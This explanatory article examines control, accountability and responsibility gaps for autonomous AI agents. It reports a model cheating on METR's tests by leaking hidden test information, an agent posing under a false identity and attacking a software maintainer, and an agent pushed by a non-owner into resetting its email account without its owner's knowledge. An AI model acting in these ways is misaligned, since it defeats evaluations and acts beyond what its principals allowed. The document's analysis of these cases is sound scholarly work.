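# Control and accountability for autonomous, general-purpose AI

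## What do control, responsibility, accountability and liability mean?

The study of control and accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) covers who directs what an AI system does and who answers for the result. Moral philosophers, lawyers, engineers and scholars of public administration all work on it, and each field has its own vocabulary. The subject has become more important because companies now offer AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps without a person approving each step, and because a single system can be used for purposes its maker never listed.

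Four terms are central to this discussion, though people use them almost interchangeably in everyday speech. Control is the power to steer or stop what a system does. Responsibility is the broadest of the four and covers any moral or legal relation of a person or organisation to an outcome or task. Accountability is a relation between two parties in which one must explain its conduct and the other can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. All four often apply to the same person, but they can apply to different people.

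### Agents, autonomy and generality

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a definition closer to current products, in which an agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that acts within an environment, for example by fetching a web page or clicking a button. Programmers call the software that makes such actions possible "tools". An AI agent asked to book a flight treats the request as a goal, plans the steps, opens the airline's site and pays, whereas a chatbot only explains how to book one.

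Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. Generality is its ability to do many tasks that nobody specified when it was built. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate real systems on a separate scale for each, from 0 to 5. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy, because it handles live traffic by itself and only occasionally requests help from a remote human, but 2 for generality, because it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5, the stand-alone chat program of 2022, gets 3 for generality, because one model translates, advises and writes code, but 2 for autonomy, because a person has to start each exchange and check the output. These ratings are judgements rather than test results, but the contrast hardly depends on the exact figures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that could also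 operate a browser, already scored 3 on both scales.

Researchers disagree about whether autonomy simply grows with ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that on Morris and colleagues' scale, higher levels of autonomy become available as systems become more general and more capable. Feng and colleagues instead treat autonomy as a design decision. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, while a simple agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. The two views are compatible up to a point, since ability limits how much autonomy is useful and somebody chooses the level within that limit. That choice matters for questions of responsibility because it can be traced to whoever made it.

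### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers were ranking levels of automation long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and the car industry uses a six-level scale for automated driving. Feng and colleagues base their scale on the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | What the user can still do |
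|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work; the agent helps on request | Direct everything; the agent's own suggestions wait for approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel | Edit the plan and the output, or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for expertise and preferences | Comment, request changes, pause the work |
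| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approve, reject, supply passwords, choose beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

One request runs through all five levels in their essay, with the model and the tools held constant: help me understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1 the user does the research, while the agent proposes search terms and completes lines of code. At level 3 the agent drafts the research plan and asks which areas of the literature deserve a closer look. At level 4 it shows the plan without inviting comment and interrupts the user only for such things as an access key to a data tool. It also picks the format of the final report and asks for a yes or no, where a level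 3 agent would have asked what the user wanted. At level 5 the finished report simply arrives. (The "consultant" here is the human. In Morris and colleagues' scale the same word describes the AI, which makes the two easy to misread side by side.)

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, already uses the scale's five levels and ties stricter controls to the higher ones. But levels 4 and 5 differ less than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues point out that users who approve one request after another may stop reading them, and that an agent that needs only one click to go out and earn money carries risks close to those of an agent that needs none. In their proposed test, an evaluator first runs the agent alone, then raises the user's involvement step by step until the agent succeeds often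 enough, and assigns the level from the amount of help it needed. This test can give the same level to a weak agent that fails alone and a strong agent whose developer told it to ask first, so it partly measures ability, which the scale was meant to leave out.

The levels describe what a user can do, which may or may not amount to meaningful human control. That standard requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and a person who understands the system to take responsibility for its conduct.

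### The parties along the chain

Several parties stand between an AI agent's construction and its effects. The developer, called the "provider" in EU law, builds the model or the agent. The deployer puts it to use in its own activity, and the user gives it a task. A third party is someone who is affected by the agent but did not build, deploy or use it. All four were involved when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) lists as candidates for responsibility the software's developers, the company that produced the car, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the State of Arizona as regulator. The software's makers and the car's manufacturer were developers, Uber was the deployer and the pedestrian was the third party. The regulator had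 none of these four roles but set the conditions under which the parties acted.

One organisation can have several of these roles. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both developer and deployer. Feng and colleagues also count an AI agent as a user when it calls on another agent, as when a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialised system, although a human usually made the first request. Lawyers call the person or organisation that an agent acts for the "principal". In legal writing, the agent has traditionally been a human, such as an attorney who acts for a client.

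### Responsibility in four senses

Someone who asks "Who is responsible?" may want to know any of several facts about these parties. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the senses of the word, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his list to AI under four headings: causal, role, moral and legal. The paper applies them to a fictitious fatal collision between a crewless ship under AI control and a crewed vessel. Adding a few invented details to that example is enough to show how the senses differ.

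A person or thing is causally responsible for an outcome if it was one of the causes, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from the legal literature, under which a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Suppose a fogged camera, a radar software fault and high speed were together enough to produce the collision, but no two of them would have been. Each is then a cause. Cameras and weather can pass this test, so causal responsibility alone does not imply blame.

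Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. This is the forward-looking sense, because the project's safety engineer has a duty to test the ship in fog whether or not a collision ever happens. Porter and colleagues add that a fair assignment should be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Expecting a human to take instant control of an autonomous vehicle is unfair because it is not achievable. An AI system can have tasks in this sense but, on their account, no moral or legal duties.

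Moral responsibility also requires that the person had sufficient control over the action and knew what he or she was doing, two conditions that Coeckelbergh traces back to Aristotle. A manager who knew that the camera failed in fog and sent the ship out anyway meets both. If the supplier had falsified the test results, the manager would lack that knowledge and would not be to blame unless the forgery was easy to spot. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions. Following the philosopher Watson, Porter and colleagues also divide moral responsibility into being the author of an act and being open to moral sanction for it.

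Legal responsibility, or liability, means that a court or authority can make someone pay compensation, obey an order or undergo punishment. Liability does not always require causal responsibility, although Porter and colleagues hold that both liability and moral responsibility presuppose it. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same four senses of responsibility to safety-critical AI, notes that the law can hold people vicariously responsible for what someone else did, even if they did nothing to cause it.

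Hart also described capacity responsibility, which means having understanding, reasoning and self-control. Porter and colleagues leave it out because they take it for granted in people. One would also look for these capacities in a machine before blaming it, and scholars mostly agree that AI systems fall short. Porter and colleagues argue that such systems are not voluntary actors, because they cannot choose to do otherwise. Coeckelbergh explicitly assumes the same conclusion and leaves undecided whether it rests on metaphysics or on social convention. Tort law, which governs compensation for wrongs, has so far avoided this debate. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares the AI system to a dog, which can injure people but is still an object in law.

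### Accountability as a relation

A person can be responsible in all of these senses without having to explain their actions to anyone, whereas accountability requires a second party. The most influential definition comes from Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor, superior or journalist. The actor must explain and justify what it has done, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences.

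Some scholars disputed the last clause, arguing that reporting, debate and judgement were enough. Bovens held that an actor who faces no possible sanctions is merely providing information, without committing itself to anything. He later softened "sanctions" to "consequences", because an ombudsman often cannot punish anybody but still gets results. For the same reason, he does not count transparency as accountability. A developer that publishes two hundred pages about the safety of its model has been transparent, but it is accountable only once a particular body can question it about those pages and its answers may have consequences.

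*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. But its own survey finds a common sequence in which the actor informs the forum, the two debate, and the forum judges. Definitions disagree about who the forum is, which matters in practice. Lindberg gives the power to sanction to the principal who delegated the task, while Bovens allows forums that delegated nothing, such as courts. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) likewise separates principal, agent and forum, because different organisations fill those roles in healthcare. AI agents need the wider definition, because the people they harm are often not the people who set them to work.

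Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi applied this relation to AI in 2023. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) summarises their analysis as covering seven features of an accountability relation (context, range, agent, forum, standards, process and implications) and four goals it can serve (compliance, report, oversight and enforcement). "Agent" here means whoever must answer, not the software. A hypothetical case illustrates the features. A bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications, turns one down, and receives a letter from its regulator.

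| Feature | The refused loan |
|---|---|
| Context | Consumer lending, where a wrong refusal can cost someone a home |
| Range | This one refusal, or every refusal of the past year if the regulator widens its inquiry |
| Agent | The bank, through a named manager |
| Forum | The financial regulator |
| Standards | Lending and discrimination law, and the bank's own credit policy |
| Process | A written request, the bank's reasons and records, then further questions |
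| Implications | No action, a fresh decision on the loan, a fine, or an order to change the system |

The bank's written reasons serve the goal of report, the regulator's examination of them serves oversight, and a fine would serve enforcement. Compliance comes earlier, when the bank takes care because it knows it may receive such a letter. *LAAF* (2026), a later framework for applications built on language models, has five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and treats the relation as broken if any is missing. For example, if the regulator had no power to order anything, the bank would face little more than an exchange of letters.

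The applicant does not appear in the table. The decision affects her, but she is a forum in Bovens's sense only if she can demand an answer and that answer may lead to consequences. Coeckelbergh would find this account incomplete because he thinks responsibility is owed to the people a decision affects, who have a moral claim to reasons whether or not any authority asks on their behalf.

### Where the terms come apart

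A firm can be liable without being to blame. Suppose a courier firm carefully chose, trained and supervised a driver, who then runs a red light on a delivery and hits a cyclist. A court can make the firm pay under vicarious liability, the rule that holds a principal legally liable for the acts of an agent or employee. The cyclist does not have to show that the firm's management did anything wrong.

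A person can be accountable for something they did not directly control. If a benefits office loses a thousand files, the minister has to explain the loss to parliament, even though she never handled the files and may not have known about the office. Parliament can question her and call for her resignation. It makes her answer for the loss partly because she can reorganise the office afterwards.

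A recent case illustrates how someone may control an AI agent without being answerable for what it does. OpenClaw is an open-source agent system that carries out long tasks with little human involvement. One OpenClaw agent, operating under an invented human identity, submitted code to an open-source software project and attacked the project's maintainer after he or she rejected it. The agent's operator could not be identified. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) checked the case and the system's public documentation against a list of 20 conditions that defeat accountability and found 17 of them. Whoever started the agent could presumably have stopped it, but the maintainer had nobody to question and no forum could summon the operator. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no amount of effort produces accountability while such an arrangement lasts, but this leaves open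 how much of the arrangement would have to change.

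## Why do autonomy and generality make responsibility harder to assign?

People are usually held responsible for what they control and can foresee. A driver who reverses over a bicycle without looking is to blame, because she was steering and knew that children leave bicycles in driveways. It is enough that a careful person would have expected something like this, even if the driver did not foresee this particular bicycle.

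The person using a simple tool can usually both control it and foresee its effects. With an AI agent, one person is less likely to be able to do both. Because the agent is autonomous, a person sets the goal but doesn't choose the steps, and one of those steps may cause harm. Because the agent is general-purpose, its developers don't know what others will use it for, and its users know little about how it works.

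### From instructions to goals

A conventional payroll program follows rules that somebody wrote. If it underpays the night shift, an investigator can find the faulty rule and usually the person who approved it. Someone who uses an agent supplies a goal instead. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to cut the company's bill for online storage by a fifth, and the agent deletes several large folders that nobody has opened for a year, which turn out to be the backups. The engineer chose the goal and gave the agent permission to delete files, but no person chose to delete unopened folders or reviewed the list before the agent deleted them.

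Managers have always delegated like this, and a new human assistant might have made the same mistake. But the company could then ask the assistant what he knew, and blame him if he had been careless. When an AI agent makes the choice, only the people who built it and the people who set it to work can answer for that choice.

Some sub-goals go against the task itself. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, saw this in June 2026 when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) classes this as cheating and detected it more often than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software, though it thinks that the wording of the prompts can affect the rate.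 (OpenAI reviewed and approved the published summary.)

Nobody had asked for these shortcuts, but now that METR has published them, a company that deploys the model can hardly claim that shortcuts were unforeseeable. It cannot predict which one the model will take, but the driver could not predict which bicycle would be in the driveway either. Autonomy therefore makes the details of the harm unforeseeable, while the general kind of harm remains largely foreseeable. How far autonomy excuses anyone depends on how specific the foresight must be. That is one of the points in dispute over Andreas Matthias's argument that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is to blame.

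Speed and volume weaken control even where a person could in principle check each step. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Suppose a shop's agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day and gets 1 per cent, or 20, of them wrong. A clerk who spent one minute on each request would need more than 33 hours to check a day's work. The shop will probably check a sample and accept that some errors get through. One can ask whether the person who made that choice acted reasonably, but that person accepted an error rate without deciding any particular customer's case.

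An agent may also divide a large task among sub-agents, each of which receives a shortened version of the request. If the user said "do not contact the client before Monday" and the first agent leaves this out when it asks a second agent to confirm some figures, the second agent may email the client on Saturday. The user gave the right instruction and the second agent followed the one it received; the error was in the first agent's message, which no person read.

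### How much work can an agent do alone?

METR usually measures an agent's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when the agent's predicted chance of completing it is one half. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each of over a hundred software tasks, mostly by paying professionals to do them, and fits a curve that relates this time to the agent's chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR warns that it is not the length of time an agent can act by itself.

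The time horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The last figure is very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the test suite contains few very long tasks. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. It has since added much longer tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models keep improving where a computer can check the answer but are weaker where the work needs judgement.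 When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

Critics think that the headline numbers mislead. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that the tasks are all software tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts based on such benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that agents can manage. Naam relies partly on OpenAI's figures on how its own researchers use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the share of tasks that agents finished alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work that would take four to eight hours. These are a company's estimates about its own products, but they come from real work.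 By either the benchmarks or OpenAI's estimates, people can now hand over half a day's work in one request.

For responsibility, the unevenness of an agent's abilities matters at least as much as the length of the tasks it can complete. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who hands over a two-hour task may not know which third it belongs to. Performance varies far more between fields. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons for work that involves looking at a screen and operating a computer are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A company that has watched an agent complete a day's programming therefore has little basis for predicting how well it will handle an ordinary web form.

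### No single intended purpose

Whether a product is defective or has been misused depends on what it is for. A kettle is for boiling water, so it is defective if it gives its owner an electric shock while boiling water, but the owner has misused it if it catches fire when they use it to melt candle wax. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, which makes these judgements harder.

Suppose a receptionist at a medical practice asks a general AI assistant to sort the morning's messages by urgency, and it puts a patient with chest pain near the bottom. It is hard to call the model defective, since its developer never offered it for sorting patients, or to call this misuse, since people commonly use such assistants to sort messages. The developer's terms may forbid medical diagnosis, but they leave open any use they don't list, and the receptionist did not think she was asking for a diagnosis.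 Much of this difficulty disappears when someone in the supply chain commits to a particular use. If a firm sells a version of the model specifically for sorting patients' messages, the product can be judged by how well it does that.

The relevant knowledge can be divided between the developer and the organisation using the model. The developer knows how it trained the model, what it tested and where the model tends to fail, but not that a receptionist at a particular medical practice will use it on patients' messages. The practice knows its patients and what a delay could do to them, but can only observe how the model behaves. Each could truthfully say that it lacked what the other knew.

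Having one organisation both build and use the models helps less than one might expect. OpenAI does both, yet the rate at which its agents succeeded without help ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring model training to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs models for customers. OpenAI learned this by measuring its own work, which few medical practices could do.

Later parties can also change the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or give it new instructions, tools or memory. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can still watch for trouble and withdraw access. A developer that releases open weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives up most of that power, because anyone can copy the model, alter it and run it privately. Suppose one firm releases such a model, a second trains it for customer service,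 a third removes its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and a fourth sells the result. If harm follows, the first firm will say that this is no longer its model, and the third that the dangerous ability was there from the start. Both may be right. The first firm could foresee that somebody would remove the safeguards, but it could not know who or when, and it could not prevent it once the weights were public. The law can treat someone who modifies a model as its developer, but it must then define how large a change makes them one.

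### The problem of many hands

Organisations had this difficulty long before computers. In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what he or she contributed and knew. He objected that blaming whoever is at the top can punish someone who had no way of knowing, and that blaming the whole group treats an official who objected the same as one who signed.

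In a hypothetical example, a wholesaler's office manager asks an agent to pay every invoice that is due. One invoice, for £18,400, is from a new supplier called Northgate Joinery. The payment tool doesn't find that name in the wholesaler's records and returns the closest match, a former supplier called Northgate Interiors. The agent pays Northgate Interiors, which becomes insolvent the following week.

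| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model sometimes treats a similar name as the same name | Train the model to stop when names differ, or warn customers | Before release, or in the next version |
| Tool builder | The search returns the closest name if it finds no exact one | Make the search return an error | When it designed the tool, or in any update |
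| Platform that hosts the agent | By default, payments under £20,000 need no approval | Lower the limit, or compare the name on the invoice with the payee | At any time before the payment |
| Deployer (the wholesaler) | Two of its suppliers have similar names | Lower its own limit, or delete former suppliers | Before it switched the agent on, and at any later review |
| User (the office manager) | Which firm the wholesaler owed | Ask to see the list of payees | On Friday before the payment, or soon after, while the bank might still recall it |

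None of the parties in the table knew everything that mattered. The tool builder knew that the search returned the closest matching name, which was harmless as long as a person read the result and noticed if the name was wrong. The wholesaler knew that two suppliers had similar names, which was harmless as long as software looked for exact names. Anyone who had known both facts would have seen the danger. The office manager knew the most about this payment but had only a few minutes to act, while the parties with the most time knew the least about it.

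Even so, each of the five could have prevented the loss, and small changes to the story would settle who deserves most of the blame. It would be the platform if it had kept its default after thirty complaints about wrong payees, or the manager if they had seen "Northgate Interiors" on the screen and carried on. This is roughly Thompson's method, and it still works here if somebody can obtain the facts in the table.

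Responsibility is harder to assign here than in a ministry, where officials can say what they knew and one minister answers to parliament for all of them. The five parties here have no common superior and an interest in blaming each other, and the step that turned two harmless facts into a loss took place inside the agent. In *The accountability vacuum*, an article for the newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery's interest group on AI, Medsker and Virmani (2026) call this kind of situation an "accountability vacuum". They say that organisations have put agents into live infrastructure, clinics and legal work before law and regulation were ready, and that nobody can simply take back a wrong output there. Their point about irreversible actions is strong, since an agent can delete a database before anyone reviews the decision. "Vacuum" fits less well in a case like the payment,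 where too many parties could be responsible and there is no agreed way to divide the blame among them.

### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in early 2026 that put six real agents into this kind of arrangement. The agents were set up with OpenClaw, the open-source agent system. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran around the clock on its own isolated virtual machine, with memory files, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

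The paper distinguishes between an agent's owner, who sets it up and controls its permissions, the provider, who supplies the underlying model, and non-owners, who are anyone else who interacts with it. In the best-known case, a researcher called Chris owned an agent called Ash, and another researcher, Natalie, was the non-owner. Natalie asked Ash to keep a secret, a made-up password, and Ash agreed. When Ash then revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing, and it eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, Ash asked again, and she approved again.

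Ash then wiped its email set-up, lost access to its mail and announced that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the message on the mail provider's website. The reset had affected only the local installation, which he had to rebuild by hand. (The paper's discussion refers to an "entire mail server", which overstates the loss.) Someone had confirmed the drastic step twice, but Chris, the only person entitled to decide, knew nothing about it.

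Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for who was at fault, without choosing among them: Natalie, the agent itself, Chris for not restricting access, the developers of OpenClaw for allowing unrestricted commands, and the provider whose training produced a model that gave way under pressure. They note that the provider shapes an agent through training and the owner shapes it through instructions and permissions, yet a non-owner could override the owner's interests just by talking to it. OpenClaw's files state who the owner is, but the model receives instructions and other text in the same stream and cannot verify who wrote what. People assume that the owner is responsible, but the agent does not reliably act on the owner's behalf. They conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs" and ask builders and deployers to state at least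 what human oversight exists, what it can achieve and which failures remain.

That conclusion is too strong for the email case. Anyone could have identified and questioned Chris and Natalie, and a log recorded every message. But nobody had a rule for dividing the fault among Chris, Natalie, OpenClaw's developers and the provider. Another of the paper's cases supports the conclusion better. A non-owner got an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a document of rules that outsiders could edit, and the agent passed the link to a second agent without anyone asking it to. The second agent's owner had done nothing except let it talk to other agents.

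A staged study can show with a single example that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens, and Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate rates. The participants were experts trying to break the agents, the permissions were unusually generous, and the software was at an early stage and buggy. The agents also resisted at times. Doug and Mira, the two agents that ran on Claude, were both asked to move a file. Mira did so, but Doug refused and then warned Mira about the person who had asked.

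The experiment also involved less autonomy than its title suggests. People started most of the agents' actions, and even when told to act alone, the agents usually came back for detailed instructions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about giving broad access to an agent that strangers can talk to than about long periods of unsupervised work. Chris lost only some time and a working mailbox, so nobody had the reason to dispute liability that the parties to a real breach would have.

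## Can there be harm for which no human is to blame?

Before Ash wiped its own email set-up, Chris and Natalie had both made choices that someone could criticise. Blame is harder to assign if everyone took reasonable care and an AI system still did serious harm. Some philosophers think nobody is to blame in that case. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004, and much of the later debate is about whether his argument works.

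### Learning machines and autonomous weapons

Matthias wrote about "learning automata", machines that adjust their behaviour to what they encounter. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) quotes one of Matthias's examples, a system that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but did much less to prevent false alarms, which can cause a healthy patient expense and great distress.

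His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A person is to blame for what a machine does only if he or she could foresee its behaviour and control it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can foresee or control it.
3. Therefore neither of them is to blame for the harm it causes.
4. The machine is not a fit target for blame either.
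5. Therefore society must either do without learning machines or accept harm for which nobody is to blame.

Matthias did not think that society could do without them, so he expected the gap to open.

His own example shows a weakness in step 2. Nobody could predict which healthy patients would get a false alarm, but the designers knew that some would, because they had chosen to guard against missed cases instead. Step 2 also needs adjusting for today's AI agents, most of which do not retrain themselves while they work and are hard to predict mainly because they choose how to carry out a task. This difference does not affect the rest of the argument, which requires only that the system be unpredictable, for whatever reason.

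Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose a weapon that selects its own targets bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow rules out blaming the programmers, because they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and because the more freely it chooses, the less its choices are theirs. He also rules out blaming the commander, who ordered the mission but could not control which target the weapon picked. The machine picked the target, but Sparrow thinks it can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and a machine cannot suffer. Since he also believes that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

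### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that AI also threatens three other kinds of responsibility.

| Gap | What is missing | Main causes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for a wrong | Many contributors, and behaviour that is hard to predict or control | A partly automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
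| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to each other | Opaque models, trade secrets, long chains of decisions | A doctor cannot tell her patient why the AI system reached the diagnosis she is using |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a public decision | Discretion moves from case officers to programmers, data analysts and private contractors | Contractors cannot or will not say why their software made mistakes about welfare benefits in some US states |
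| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can carry it out | Unclear professional roles, poor training, pressure from superiors | A manager sincerely believes that her product's effects on privacy are not her concern |

Moral accountability covers everyday questions, such as why someone arrived late, that people often ask without wanting to blame anybody. Public accountability is the relationship that Bovens described, applied to government. Active responsibility is forward-looking, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say it can fail in two ways. A person may not see that she has a duty, like the manager in the table, or may be unable to fulfil it, like a soldier who knows he must use a new weapon lawfully but lacks the training to do so or the strength to resist his superiors.

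Da Silva objects to putting all four problems under one name. He defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility people strongly feel somebody should bear and the responsibility the leading theories allow anybody to assign. The other problems have different causes and need different remedies. For example, a rule that government software must be explainable may improve public accountability but do nothing for a victim who wants redress. The dispute is partly about words, but Da Silva is right that closing one gap may leave another open.

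Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticise three common responses. Fatalists, among whom they count Matthias and Sparrow, see the gap as new and insoluble, although companies and bureaucracies were causing harm for which nobody was to blame long before machines could learn. Deflationists say that the gap is neither new nor a problem. Solutionists take it seriously but expect one technical or legal remedy to close it. Making a model explainable, for example, may let an expert reconstruct a decision months later even though nobody could have predicted it. Explainability isn't always necessary for blame either, since a commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon can be to blame for sending it. New liability rules may get a victim paid without settling who acted wrongly, and a company that can easily afford the payments has little reason to change. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci instead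 propose designing both institutions and machines for meaningful human control.

### Accidents that nobody could reasonably prevent

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller gave the best-known deflationist argument in 2016. They accept that AI will sometimes cause harm for which nobody is culpable, but they compare this to bridges, which sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions. Society tolerates such collapses. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present the argument, society has a duty to reduce the total risk from a technology and to minimise the risk to each person. Engineers must therefore make failures as rare as is technically feasible. If they do, nobody is to blame for the accidents that remain, and Simpson and Müller see nothing morally wrong with that.

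Gaps in responsibility are not new, and they do not require a complicated machine. Da Silva describes a three-member committee at an employee-owned firm. The committee will cut pay to fund a safety measure only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions. Each member answers no to a different question, so each opposes the pay cut. But every question gets two yes votes out of three, so the cut goes through. An employee who feels wronged by the cut cannot find a member who wanted it.

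The best reply to Simpson and Müller is that they assume we already know what reasonable care is. Engineers and courts have had a long time to work this out for bridges, but they are still arguing about it for AI, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the comparison comes close to begging the question. They also worry that "technically feasible" leaves the decision to engineers, who may honestly conclude that they did all anyone could expect. Courts once left the standard of care in medicine largely to doctors' opinion but have been moving away from this, partly because the profession's opinion may reflect its own interests. The reply shows that nobody can yet say which AI accidents are tolerable, though it does not show that none are. This is harder to settle for a general-purpose agent than for a bridge, because no single failure rate would suit all of the agent's varied uses.

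Other critics trace blame to the earlier decision to use an unpredictable system. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew that one was possible and drove anyway. Likewise, an officer who arms a child soldier is responsible if the child kills civilians. The chapter concludes that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, or the owner of a self-driving car, can be responsible too. Neither can predict the particular accident, but both know, or should know, what kinds of accident can happen.

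This is a good answer to Sparrow. If the programmers' excuse is that they warned the army, the army knew about the danger, and the commander's lack of control during the mission matters less. The argument also answers Matthias when the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which seems to include much of the harm that AI agents do. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain if even the general kind of harm was unforeseeable.

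But knowing about a risk is not enough to make someone blameworthy. Every driver knows that she might hit a cyclist, yet few people would blame a healthy driver who did so because a sound tyre burst. The driver with epilepsy is to blame because it was unreasonable to impose that risk on others. If somebody buys a self-driving car because it injures half as many people as human drivers do, and it then hits a cyclist, it seems odd to blame the owner for choosing the safer car. Examining the decision to deploy a system therefore identifies people who were reckless or careless, but those who had good reason to deploy it are in the same position as the builders of a bridge that collapses.

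### Gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think that responsibility gaps do not exist and that the whole debate should be about unacceptable risk. They argue that some supposed gaps are just accidents, for which nobody should be blamed, and that in other cases somebody is indirectly to blame. In their example, a machine injures a factory worker because the safety officers and facility managers failed to put protective measures in place. The staff who ran the machine have an excuse, but the officers and managers do not. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the same reasoning to reject the worry that companies could use autonomous machines to escape blame, since anyone who set up a machine for that purpose would be to blame for doing so.

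They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. There is a gap only if blame is fitting and there is nobody to blame. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame somebody, and we can only have a reason to do what is possible. So it must be possible to blame somebody, which contradicts the claim that there is nobody to blame.

This argument works against their own definition of a gap but not against Da Silva's. People can strongly feel that somebody should bear the blame for a death even if, on the best theory, nobody should, which may be uncomfortable but isn't a contradiction. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would answer that the feeling is a mistake. Sparrow pointed out that a human who did what the weapon did would immediately face a war crimes charge. They reply that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child than an adult, and that nobody thinks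 something is missing when a child escapes blame. But when a child does serious harm, people usually ask what the parents were doing, and the dispute is over the corresponding question about a machine.

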